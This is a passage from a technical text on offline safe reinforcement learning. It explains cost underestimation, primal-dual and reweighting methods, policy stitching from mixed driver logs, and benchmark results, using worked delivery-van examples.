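Cost errors also tend to be underestimates, which are the dangerous kind. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. A method that picks the lower estimate gets a 4 three times out of four, so the estimate it picks averages 4.5. With ten such actions, the average is barely above 4. Bootstrapping then passes the underestimate on to earlier states. Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where the program could keep collecting data. They compared a standard method's cost estimates with the average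 cost of 100 test episodes and found that the method severely underestimated its costs and often exceeded the cost limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies the same bias as the main cause of violations during training.

Wu and colleagues apply pessimism to cost by adding a margin to the estimate, whereas pessimism about reward subtracts one. They train several cost models on the same data and use the average estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If five models estimate 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.63. With a multiple of 2, the adjusted cost is about 5.3, and the method rejects the policy. In their setting, the program then collects data near the limit, which brings the models closer together, but with a fixed log the disagreement remains. *Feasibility-Aware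 Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes an approach for fixed logs that trains the cost model to give unsafe and unlogged actions at least a chosen minimum cost. This steers the policy away from those actions, but the chosen minimum doesn't measure how harmful they are.

A pessimistic algorithm that picks the policy with the highest lower bound on reward always has a policy to pick. If it must also keep the upper bound on cost within a limit, it may have none, because every policy's upper bound could exceed that limit.

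### How much data it takes to certify rare harm

The width of the margin depends on how many relevant records the log contains. Suppose merging into a short gap causes a collision with probability $p$, and the log contains $n$ independent merges without a single collision. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

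The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the limit is one collision in 10,000 merges, the company needs about 30,000 merges without a collision. If merges make up 2% of the log, the company needs a log of about 1.5 million records.

This calculation is a favorable one. The Hoeffding margin from the first section does not account for how rare the harm is, and would require about 184 million merges for the same precision. A single collision in the log would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 merges.

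A safe policy can also fail the test. If the true collision rate is one in 20,000 merges, half of what the limit allows, 30,000 merges pass without a collision only about 22% of the time. At one in 100,000, the figure is 74%. The calculation also assumes that the merges are independent and took place in the conditions the new policy will meet, so 30,000 merges by three drivers on one dry motorway are much weaker evidence.

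Ranking policies by reward needs far less data. If one policy arrives on time 10 percentage points more often than another, that difference is about two standard errors with 200 trips under each.

### The Lagrangian method, step by step

The calculation above certifies one fixed policy. To find a good policy in the first place, a program has to search through many, and the usual way to do so under a cost limit is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method. It puts a price $\lambda$ on cost and works with

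$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)+\lambda\,\bigl(\kappa-J_C(\pi)\bigr)$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's expected return and expected cost return, and $\kappa$ is the limit. The program repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the cost of the current policy.
2. Raise the price if the cost is above the limit, and lower it (though never below zero) if the cost is below.
3. Change the policy to increase reward minus price times cost.

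The cautious driver from the first section has an average cost of 2, and the hurried driver has an average cost of 22. Suppose they cover 40 and 60 km per trip, and the cost limit is 5. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, their scores are $40-2\lambda$ and $60-22\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda=1$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the program selects the hurried driver, whose cost is over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the program selects the cautious driver, and $\lambda$ falls. As a result, $\lambda$ stays close to 1, and the program selects the hurried driver in 15% of the rounds. The average cost is then 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 22 = 5, and the average distance is 43 km.

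Many theoretical versions return exactly this mixture. One policy from the search, chosen at random before each trip, drives the whole trip. The limit holds on average, but the hurried 15% of trips have an average cost of 22, so the method meets the average target but not the target for every episode.

The theory usually also assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost below the limit by a positive margin $\varphi$. If rewards and costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 per step, the optimal penalty per unit of cost is then at most $1/\varphi$. A limit of zero can't satisfy the condition, because no policy has a negative cost.

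In practice, the loop that adjusts the penalty weight is often unstable. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues write in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such methods oscillate, diverge or end up with policies that earn almost no reward. Their method chooses among a few fixed weights instead of adjusting one continuously, which avoids a separate cost evaluation in each round. In their tests, two weights were enough for strong results, and using more than five helped little. But each weight has its own best policy, and the log may cover some of these policies and not others.

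### Policies that appear only during the search

With a fixed log, the first step of the loop is the weak point. In an early round, the penalty on cost may be low, and the best policy under that penalty may use the tunnel no driver ever took. The company would never deploy this intermediate policy, but the program uses its estimated cost to set the next penalty. If the estimate is too low, the penalty falls when it should rise, and the next policy may rely even more on unlogged actions. If the estimate is too high, the penalty rises for every policy, including those the log covers well.

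Pessimism solves the corresponding problem for reward, but it doesn't carry over directly to a cost limit, as Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) explain in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. To prove that the policy updates are good, they only have to compare each policy with the best one, and suitably pessimistic estimates are enough for that. To prove that the Lagrange multiplier updates are good, they need the sign of $\kappa-J_C(\pi_k)$, which depends on whether the current policy $\pi_k$ is truly above or below the limit. This requires measuring the policy's cost against the limit, not just ranking the policy against others.

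Their algorithm, PDCA, therefore runs a separate cost evaluation for each intermediate policy, and its guarantee requires the log to cover every candidate policy. In return, the reward is within order $\epsilon$ of the best possible and the cost is at most order $\epsilon$ above the limit. Leaving out logarithms and the discount factor, the data needed grow as

$$n \;\propto\; \frac{C_2^2}{\varphi^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

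so halving the margin $\varphi$ quadruples the requirement. $C_2$ is a milder relative of the concentrability coefficient, the root mean square of the ratios instead of the largest one. In the earlier example of a policy that spends 1% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.01% of the log, $C_2$ is about 1.4, while the largest ratio is 100. But $C_2$ is still infinite if any candidate does something the log lacks.

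Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) object in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that for safety work this would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action. The company could restrict the candidates to policies close to the log, but the guarantee would then concern only the best policy in that smaller set. The guarantee also depends on exact conditions that neural networks may not meet. In Hong and colleagues' own tests, a practical version of PDCA had costs of 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit on four simulated tasks.

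### WSAC: a fixed penalty and a reference policy

Wei and colleagues conjecture that primal-dual methods can't do without coverage of all policies. Their algorithm, WSAC, has no price to adjust. It compares each candidate with a reference policy and maximizes

$$\text{(gain in reward)}\;-\;\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ \text{increase in cost}\bigr)$$

with a large, fixed $\lambda$. The program estimates both quantities pessimistically, using value functions that roughly fit the log. A candidate gets no credit for costing less than the reference, so there is no trade-off for a price to balance.

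The log then has to cover only the reference policy. If the model can represent the value functions of all candidates, the learned policy's reward falls below the reference's by at most an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, and its cost exceeds the reference's by at most a similar error plus $1/((1-\gamma)\lambda)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 and $\lambda=2{,}000$, that last term is 0.01, where the cost per step is at most 1.

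Wei and colleagues note that using the optimal policy as the reference would make the result nearly optimal. However, the algorithm needs the reference's action probabilities, so one would already need to have the optimal policy. The realistic choice is the logged policy or an imitation of it. WSAC then guarantees the baseline target, so if the logged policy breaks the limit, the guarantee allows the learned policy to break it too. In a small simulated problem with logs from mixtures of an optimal and a random policy, WSAC did better than guaranteed, meeting the limit even when the logged policy broke it.

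### POCC and PDOCRL: reweighting the log

Wei and colleagues' conjecture is too strong if it is meant to include every primal-dual method. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) had already studied constrained problems in which the log covers a single policy, and their primal-dual method works when there are finitely many states. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives a primal-dual method for linear models, using feature coverage. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (*Safe and Efficient*, 2024) and Ko and colleagues extend the idea to more general models.

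Their methods, POCC and PDOCRL, give each logged step a weight $w(s,a)$, so that the weighted log represents the occupancy of a new policy. The cost of that policy is the weighted average of the logged costs. If each van trip is a single decision and the log contains 80% cautious and 20% hurried trips, weights of 1.0625 for cautious trips and 0.75 for hurried ones produce the earlier 85/15 mixture. The weighted cost is then 0.8 × 1.0625 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 22 = 5. The price update uses this average, which involves only logged steps, so the program never has to evaluate an intermediate policy that the log doesn't cover.

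When there are many decisions, most sets of weights don't correspond to any possible policy, because the weighted visits to each state must match the weighted arrivals there. Without this requirement, the weights could include the quick end of a trip but leave out the risky junction on the way to it.

POCC allows a small mismatch in these visits and loosens the cost limit slightly so that noise in the log doesn't exclude the best policy. The resulting excess over the limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model contains the best policy's weights and that a second set of functions can measure the mismatch for any candidate weights. They also need the logged policy's action probabilities to convert the weights into a policy, and suggest estimating these from the log if they are unknown.

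The constants in their bound are large. With weights of at most 5, a discount factor of 0.95, a logarithmic term of 20 and a million records, the bound guarantees only that the cost per step is at most 3.8 above the limit, even though that cost can never be more than 1. The bound is useful for showing how the error shrinks with more records, but it gives no meaningful guarantee for a log of this size.

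Zhang and colleagues also tested POCC on a 64-square grid containing holes, with a cost limit of zero and logs from mixtures of an optimal and a random policy. POCC found the optimal path even from purely random data. COptiDICE, an earlier reweighting method, did well when the optimal policy made up 75% of the mixture but failed when most of the data were random. In a grid this small, 200 random trajectories probably cover most of what the optimal policy does, so random data limit learning less than they would on a road network.

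Ko and colleagues show that a common way of converting weights into a policy, imitating the logged actions in proportion to their weights, can fail. They construct a problem with two states and two actions in which, for any log size, there are weights that contain the right answer but, with a probability of at least 1/4, lead this procedure to a policy worth 1/14 instead of 1/2. PDOCRL avoids the conversion by learning the policy and the weights together, and it doesn't require knowing the logged policy.

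### Spurious saddle points

PDOCRL looks for a saddle point of the Lagrangian. At a saddle point, no other weights or policy in the model would raise $L$, and no other cost-limit multiplier or value function in the model would lower it. The value functions are used to check that weighted visits and arrivals match. If the model contains too few value functions, some mismatches go undetected, and a saddle point may be *spurious*, meaning its policy isn't optimal.

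Ko and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 1/2. From the start, one action leads to state X or Y with equal probability, and the other leads to Y with probability 3/4. X gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. From Y, a good action has a 1/2 chance of reaching a state that gives 4 at every step forever, and a bad action has a 1/4 chance. Otherwise, both actions lead to a dead end with no reward. Under the best policy, X and Y are both worth 2, and the start is worth 1.

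Suppose the weights imply that the second action at the start always leads to X. This is impossible, but the error can't be detected using the optimal value function, because it gives X and Y the same value. If the model contains no other value function, these weights are part of a saddle point. They include no visits to Y, so a default rule chooses the action there. If it chooses the bad action, the policy's value is only 5/8.

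Every policy in this example meets the limit, so the error affects only reward. Cost can go missing in the same way. Suppose each step in Y had a cost, and the model still contained only that one value function. The weighted cost would be zero, although the policy visits Y in three quarters of episodes. (Ko and colleagues' theorem also requires the model to contain the best value function for each constraint, which this variation leaves out.)

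To rule out spurious saddle points, Ko and colleagues assume Slater's condition and a model that can represent the value functions of every candidate policy, including those for certain combinations of reward and cost. In the example, the faulty policy's own value function gives X a value of 2 and Y a value of 1, which exposes the mismatch. Although the log has to cover only one policy, nobody can use it to verify that the model is adequate for every candidate policy.

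| Method | Policies the log must cover | Main other requirements | Guarantee on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDCA | Every candidate | Value functions of all candidates; a margin below the limit | At most order $\epsilon$ above the limit |
| WSAC | The reference policy | Value functions of all candidates; access to the reference policy | Slightly above the reference's cost at most |
| POCC | The best safe policy | A second set of functions to detect mismatches; the logged policy, known or estimated | Above the limit by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ |
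| PDOCRL | The best safe policy | Value functions of all candidates; a margin below the limit; a known bound on the coefficient | At most $\epsilon$ above the limit |

### What "near-feasible" concedes

With probability at least $1-\delta$, PDOCRL returns a policy whose average reward per step is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best safe policy and whose average cost per step is at most $\epsilon$ above the limit. The amount of data required grows as $(C^\star)^2/\epsilon^2$, where $C^\star$ is the bound on the best policy's concentrability coefficient.

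Exceeding the limit by $\epsilon = 0.01$ matters little if the limit is 0.2. If the limit is 0.0001, the same tolerance allows 101 times the permitted harm, and if the limit is zero, any positive tolerance permits some violations. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 makes the $1/\epsilon^2$ factor alone 100 million. The $3/n$ calculation needed only 30,000 clean samples because it used the fact that the harm was rare and concerned one policy chosen in advance.

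One can make up for the tolerance by giving the algorithm a stricter limit than the real one, unless the real limit is already zero. Hong and colleagues prove that PDCA then stays within the real limit, still on average over episodes, and needs the same order of data. In the example of the two drivers, aiming for a cost of 4.5 instead of 5 reduces the average distance from 43 km to 42.5 km. The same approach works for PDOCRL if its assumptions also hold for the best policy under the stricter limit.

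In Ko and colleagues' tests on eight simulated tasks, only PDOCRL kept its average cost below the limit on every task. Its average normalized reward was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for imitating the logged trajectories that met the limit. On three tasks, its reward was near zero or below.

### Keeping to the logged policy where data are thin

SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues' method from the first section, copies the logged policy's probability for any action with too few examples. Suppose the logged policy at a junction waits 70% of the time, slows down 25% and merges 5%, and the log has too few merges to judge them. SPIBB keeps merging at 5% and moves the other 95% to either waiting or slowing down, whichever looks better.

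As a result, the learned policy still merges 5% of the time even if the few recorded merges went badly. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This variant was safer in their experiments, but they have no safety proof for it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) presents a later version that allows small changes to the probabilities of rare actions, with stricter limits where the estimates are less certain. Its experiments used a threshold of 10 examples for the original method, whereas the theory required about 8 million in the small grid described earlier.

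When reward and harm are combined into a single score, the score can rise even though harm increases. If one kilometre counts as much as one unit of cost, a policy that drives 10 km further and causes 8 more units of cost scores 2 points higher. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by requiring the new policy to do about as well as the logged one, or better, on each objective separately. This takes only modestly more data, because the error margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives. But the algorithm applies the requirement in every state, which rules out policies that take slightly more risk at one junction in exchange for much less at the next.

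Satija and colleagues give practical reasons for comparing a new policy with the logged one. A concentrability coefficient for all policies is hard to compute and may be infinite, while the logged policy's performance can be estimated from the data. They also point out that constrained methods assume the right limit is known in advance. A hospital may find it easier to require that a new treatment policy be no worse than current practice than to choose a limit. They apply their method to records of sepsis treatment.

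If the logged policy exceeds a fixed cost limit, a new policy that is no worse than the logged one may still exceed it. Satija and colleagues explain how to check the fixed limit as well, by subtracting the estimated reduction from the logged policy's cost and adding the margin of error. This gives an upper bound on the new policy's cost. Suppose the logged policy's average cost is 6, the limit is 5 and the total margin is 0.5. An estimated reduction of 1.8 gives an upper bound of 4.7, which meets the limit. An estimated reduction of 1.2 gives a bound of 5.3, so the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

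Another option with a mixed log is to use one of its safer behavior policies as the baseline. A policy that produced a share $w_j$ of the log has a concentrability coefficient of at most $1/w_j$, because each state-action pair appears in the log at least $w_j$ times as often as it does under that policy alone. The cautious driver produced 80% of the van log, so the coefficient is at most 1.25. If WSAC used an imitation of this driver as its reference, its guarantee would start from a cost of about 2 instead of 6. If the cautious driver had produced only 1% of the log, the coefficient could be as high as 100. To imitate the cautious driver, the company has to know which trips were that driver's.

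## Mixing behavior policies: stitching, averaging and imbalance

Most logs record several drivers. A program that imitates such a log copies the average of their habits, including the bad ones, while one that evaluates each decision by its consequences can combine the good habits of different drivers into a policy safer than any single driver's.

### A small share of a large log

The previous section gave a bound of $1/w$ on the concentrability coefficient of a behavior policy that produced a share $w$ of the log. A similar bound holds for a target that nobody followed exactly. Suppose the target has a coefficient of $C$ when compared with the data of policy $j$ alone. Each state-action pair appears in the whole log at least $w$ times as often as in that policy's own data, so

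$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\; C\,d_j(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{C}{w}\,d_0(s,a)$$

where $d_j$ is the occupancy of policy $j$. The target's coefficient in the whole log is therefore at most $C/w$. If $C$ is 3 and the driver produced 5% of the log, the coefficient is at most 60.

The whole log is also 20 times as large as the driver's part, which offsets the apparent loss. With 10,000 records from this driver, the driver's part is worth about 10,000/3, or 3,300, records of the target itself. The whole log of 200,000 records is worth at least 200,000/60, which is also about 3,300. Other drivers' data therefore do little harm to a pessimistic method, but they can harm imitation, because every added trip shifts the average that imitation copies.

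Knowing which policy produced each record helps in checking value estimates. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes logs in which each record is tagged with its policy. The method can then check its estimates on each policy's data separately, so that an overestimate on one policy's data doesn't cancel an underestimate on another's.

The bound $C/w$ is based on a single driver. The true coefficient can be far lower than this bound when several drivers each cover part of the target policy's behavior.

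### Two half-safe drivers

Suppose that on every trip, a van crosses a depot yard and then merges onto a motorway. At each of these two stages, the driver can take a safe action with cost 0 or an unsafe one with cost 1. Between the stages, every van passes the same gate in the same recorded state. Drivers A and B each made half of the trips.

| | In the yard | On the motorway | Cost of each trip |
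|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Driver B | Unsafe | Safe | 1 |
| Target policy | Safe | Safe | 0 |

Every logged trip has a safety cost of 1, but the log still covers the target well. Each of the four combinations of place and action makes up a quarter of the logged steps, and the target divides its steps equally between the two safe ones, so the coefficient is 0.5/0.25 = 2. It would be infinite with either driver's data alone, because A never merges safely and B never crosses the yard safely.

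A method based on value iteration finds the target by working backwards. In B's trips, a safe merge from the gate costs 0, so the lowest possible cost from the gate onwards is 0. In A's trips, the safe action in the yard costs 0 and leads to the gate, so the lowest possible cost of a whole trip is also 0. Joining parts of different trajectories like this is called stitching. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier offline methods mostly stitch implicitly, through bootstrapping, while some newer ones join segments explicitly.

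The gain can be large. With ten stages and ten drivers, each careful in a different stage and careless in the other nine, every logged trip has a cost of 9. A policy that is careful in every stage has a cost of 0 and a coefficient of only 10. Imbalance matters more than the number of drivers. If A made 99% of the trips in the two-stage log, all the safe merges would come from B's 1%, and the coefficient would be 100.

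### What a clone of the same log does

Behavior cloning trained on the equal mixture learns to choose the safe action half the time in the yard and half the time at the gate. If the learned policy depends only on the current state, the two choices are independent, so a quarter of its trips have a total cost of 0, half have a cost of 1 and a quarter have a cost of 2.

The clone's average cost is still 1, because an exact clone has the same occupancy as the log. But if the company had set a limit of 1 for every trip, all the logged trips would have met it, while the clone would break it on one trip in four. Averaging two drivers can therefore break the every-episode target even when both drivers always met it. A clone that remembered its action in the yard could avoid this by continuing as the same driver, with a cost of exactly 1 on every trip.

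Changing the drivers' shares of the trips doesn't lower the average either. If A made a share $w$ of the trips, the clone is unsafe with probability $1-w$ in the yard and $w$ on the motorway, and these probabilities always add up to 1.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) compares imitation and stitching in small grid worlds. In one, the log came from a random agent walking among patches of lava, and only 3.1% of its episodes earned any reward. CRR, a method that imitates mainly the logged actions that its value estimates favor, earned more than the best episode in the log, so it must have combined parts of several episodes. But a log that permits stitching does not guarantee that a given method will do it. On the same log, CQL, which lowers the estimated value of unlogged actions, beat the average episode but not the best one, and cloning failed. In a harder task with a simulated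 running robot, CRR did not improve on its data.

A further experiment pooled trajectories from policies of different quality. When CQL's training objective strongly favored logged actions, CQL learned the same 17-step route as cloning. With a weaker preference it found a 13-step route, but when the preference was weakened further it failed to learn. Someone with only a log would have trouble choosing the right strength, since the experiment found it by testing the learned policies.

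### Asking for a good result

Some methods skip value estimates and learn to predict a driver's action from the state and the eventual result of the trip. At deployment, the user requests a good result and the method supplies the actions that preceded such results in the log. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data this approach produces the policy

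$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the mixed policy behind the log and $g$ is the requested return from state $s$ onwards.

The formula works the same way for cost. In the two-stage log, it is undefined for a request of cost 0 from the yard, because no logged trip had that total and the denominator is therefore zero. A request for cost 1 gives each action in the yard a probability of one half, since every trip had that total. Requesting cost 0 at the gate is possible because B's trips provide examples, but the choice in the yard would still be random and the average cost would be 0.5. The formula doesn't favor A's careful driving in the yard because A always merged unsafely afterward.

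Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar example with two data-collecting processes, and conclude that these methods can't stitch in general, even with infinite data. They also construct a four-state problem, in which every action has a fully predictable outcome, where the method needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ samples for trips of $H$ steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion samples. Value-based methods avoid this growth because they need data that covers the individual steps, not entire good trips.

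In one simulation, a point moves around a plane, earning a reward inside a central region and a penalty in the ring around it. The logged random walks that reached the center had usually spent more time in the ring than in the center, so few walks, if any, had a positive return. The return-conditioned methods never learned to earn a positive return.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this weakness of the Decision Transformer is limited to tasks that require stitching. When the log already contains good trips, learning from whole trips can be an advantage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned methods could beat value-based ones with only 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task. The value-based methods recovered on a related expert dataset with 200 times as many trajectories.

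### When the trips never meet

Without the shared gate, the safe way through the yard leads to a north ramp and the unsafe way leads to a south ramp. A always merges unsafely from the north, and B always merges safely from the south. The target has to merge safely from the north, which neither A nor B did, so its coefficient is infinite. Every policy that keeps to the logged actions has a cost of exactly 1.

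The action that is safe on the south ramp might also have a cost of 0 on the north ramp, or it might have a cost of 3 because a wall hides the traffic. As with the unused tunnel, the log is the same in both cases, so no method can guarantee a cost below 1 without an assumption, such as that the two ramps are alike.

The original example also works only if the gate is the same state for both drivers. If A's care in the yard makes A late, and the log doesn't record the time, A may merge unsafely because A has no time left to wait for a gap. B's safe merges would then be weak evidence that the stitched policy can merge safely after a slow start.

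A few trips by a third driver who is safe in both stages would settle the question. If that driver made 2% of the trips, the target's coefficient would be 50, which is the $C/w$ bound with $C=1$ and $w=0.02$.

### Measuring the diversity of a log

The coefficient requires knowledge of the target policy, which is what the company is trying to find. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes two measures that don't. *Trajectory quality* places the log's average return $\bar g$ on a scale from a weak policy to an expert:

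$$\text{TQ}=\frac{\bar g(\text{log})-\bar g(\text{weak})}{\bar g(\text{expert})-\bar g(\text{weak})}$$

*State-action coverage* is the number of different state-action pairs in the log, divided by the number in a reference log of the same size. The reference log contains everything an agent did while learning by trial and error.

The study behind these measures used 150 logs from six simple environments. Each log came from a random policy, an expert, an expert that took a random action 20% of the time, a mix of 80% random and 20% expert data, or a whole training run. The researchers trained nine methods on every log, five times each, making 6,750 runs.

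Cloning needed high trajectory quality. DQN and its relatives, which learn values without keeping the policy close to the logged data, needed high state-action coverage. Methods that keep the policy close to the data, including CQL and CRR, performed well if either measure was high or both were moderate. These results come from environments where actions had predictable consequences, most of which offered only a small set of possible actions. The scores are for the best policy found at any point in training, which the researchers identified by testing in the environment.

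Neither measure depends on what a safe policy would do. If we score trajectory quality from 0 for a cost of 2 to 1 for a cost of 0, the two-stage log scores 0.5 whether or not the drivers share a gate, though stitching is possible only when they do. State-action coverage does distinguish the two cases, because the log contains all four possible pairs with the gate but only four of six with separate ramps. But a log of only the target's own trips would contain two of those six pairs, though it would show everything a safe driver needs.

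*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* suggests simpler indicators, such as the spread of rewards, actions and episode lengths. For safety data, Liu and colleagues plot each trajectory's total reward against its total cost, and the upper edge of the points shows the highest logged reward at each cost. Such a plot can also fail to show that stitching is possible. In the two-stage log, every point lies at cost 1, although stitching could produce a policy with cost 0.

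### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL, Liu and colleagues' benchmark from the first section, contains data from policies trained under a range of cost limits. Of its 38 tasks, 21 use SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots must avoid hazards, stay inside boundaries or keep to a speed limit. Another 8 use BulletSafetyGym, which has shorter episodes, and 9 use MetaDrive.

Removing trajectories with nearly the same reward and cost keeps a wide range of totals, but different behavior can produce equal totals. If A's and B's trips covered the same distance, they would fall on the same point of the plot, and this step could remove one driver's trips and make stitching impossible.

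Three filters turn each dataset into harder versions. The first changes the number of trajectories. The second removes trajectories in a chosen range of reward and cost, which imitates a log from overly cautious or overly risky drivers. The third relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward to simulate errors in the data. With more data, most methods incurred lower costs. With more false labels, some methods did much worse, including CPQ, a value-based method, which earned less reward and caused more harm in the SafetyGymnasium tasks.

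The benchmark also shows how much safety one can gain by choosing what to imitate. Liu and colleagues cloned either all trajectories or only those within the cost limit. Their 2023 averages over a selection of tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1, were as follows:

| Environment | Cloning everything: reward | Cloning everything: cost | Cloning safe trajectories: reward | Cloning safe trajectories: cost |
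|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive | 0.49 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

On the Bullet tasks, selection cut the cost by three quarters and the reward by a sixth. On one MetaDrive task, however, cloning only the safe trajectories produced a cost of 3.25, compared with 1.80 for cloning everything. The selection may have been too small for the program to imitate well.

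These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares cloning with a newer sequence model, RCDT, on five tasks with a speed limit, using full and highly imbalanced data. Cloning exceeded the cost limit in all 20 settings, while RCDT met it in all 20. The choice of data still makes a large difference on a wider set of tasks. In the 15 DSRL tasks of *Certified Safety Curation*, cloning all trajectories met the limit on 2 tasks, and cloning only the safe ones met it on 12.

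The reward lost through selection varied widely. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the risky trajectories were nearly worthless, so selection reduced the cost from 175 to 6, with a limit of 20, and barely changed the reward. They were valuable in PointGoal1, a navigation task, where selection reduced the cost from 37 to 13 but also removed 40% of the reward.

On the other three tasks, the clone exceeded the limit even though every trajectory it imitated had met it. *Certified Safety Curation* attributes the larger excesses to imitation errors. Another cause may be that some of the imitated trajectories stayed within the limit by chance. On the tasks where the clone succeeded, its average cost met the limit, but individual episodes could still exceed it. Based on test episodes from all 15 tasks, the same study estimates that the chance of an episode exceeding the limit is 24% for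 clones of the safe trajectories and 63% for clones of all the trajectories.

### Selecting whole trips or single steps

Selecting whole trips from the two-stage log can't help, because every trip has a cost of 1. Selecting single steps would work, because a clone trained on only the safe steps has a cost of 0. This might suggest that selecting steps is the better method in general.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, cloning short safe segments met the cost limit on only 2 of the 15 tasks, compared with 12 for cloning whole safe trajectories. The study also tested weighting each step by how much safer it seemed than the alternatives. Even with exact cost information, this produced costs of 235 and 169 on two tasks with a limit of 20. On PointGoal1, however, five of eleven configurations of the method met the limit, with more reward than the study's own clone.

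The study's explanation is that avoiding harm takes a whole sequence of actions, and reweighting breaks these sequences up. A van that approaches a bend too fast incurs no cost until it is in the bend, so a short segment of the approach looks safe. Looking further ahead in the same trip may not solve the problem. In the two-stage log, the total cost is 1 after either action in the yard, because the recorded later cost depends on what that driver did next, not on what the new policy would do. Successful stitching requires estimating the new policy's later costs, and the previous section showed how easily such estimates go wrong.

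When a log contains complete safe trajectories, selecting them is the more dependable choice. *Certified Safety Curation* ranks trajectories with a learned safety score and checks the selection against 200 trajectories labeled safe or unsafe. The test has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. The selection passed on only four of the 15 tasks.

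On the four certified tasks, the researchers retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which takes both a reward request and a cost request. All 36 runs met the limit. When trained on the full logs, CDT had exceeded the limit on eight navigation tasks at every cost request tried, even at a fifth of the limit. Two of those eight were among the certified tasks, and on these two, changing the data brought CDT within the limit after lowering the cost request had failed to.

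The certificate applies only to the training data, not to the policy learned from it. On a swimming task that failed certification, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the cloned policy's cost was 59, well above the limit of 20. Selecting more trajectories reduced the cost to 15.

### Conservative and tempting data

The drivers in a log may be too careful or too careless for a given limit. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) defines both cases by comparison with the best policy that meets the limit. A *conservative* policy has a lower expected reward and a lower expected cost than that policy. A *tempting* policy has a higher expected reward, so it must break the limit, because otherwise it would be the best safe policy. A dataset is conservative or tempting if the policy that produced it is.

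Whether logged data are conservative or tempting depends on the cost limit as well as the data. The previous section's cautious and hurried drivers have average costs of 2 and 22. If no policy within the limit of 5 does better than the best mixture of the two, the cautious driver's data are conservative and the hurried driver's are tempting. If the limit were 22, the hurried driver would meet it, and the same data would no longer be tempting.

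The distinction matters most for methods that keep the learned policy close to the log. Closeness to conservative data costs reward, and closeness to tempting data causes violations. Yao and colleagues bound the difference in expected cost between a learned policy $\pi$ and the best safe policy $\pi^\star$:

$$|J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi^\star)|\le\frac{2c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(D_{\text{TV}}(d^{\mathcal D},d^{\star})+\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\star}\bigl[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^\star(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

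Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, $d^{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of states in the data, and $d^\star$ is the distribution of states under the best safe policy. $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first term measures how far the states in the data differ from those under the best safe policy, and the second measures how far the learned actions differ from that policy's actions.

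With $c_{\max}=1$ and a discount factor of 0.95, two distances of 0.05 allow a cost difference of up to 4. Once the distances add up to 0.5, the bound is 20, which is the highest discounted cost possible, so the company learns nothing from it. A large distance doesn't prove the learned policy is unsafe, since this is only an upper bound.

In the two-stage log, the first term is zero because A, B and the target visit the same states equally often. The second term is one half for the clone and zero for the stitched policy, so the danger of such a log depends entirely on the learner.

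However, the proof assumes that the states a learned policy visits lie between those in the data and those the best policy visits. Yao and colleagues say this holds "in general" but don't prove it. Offline learning is prone to producing policies that drift into states found in neither set, which would violate the assumption.

### Reweighting the log

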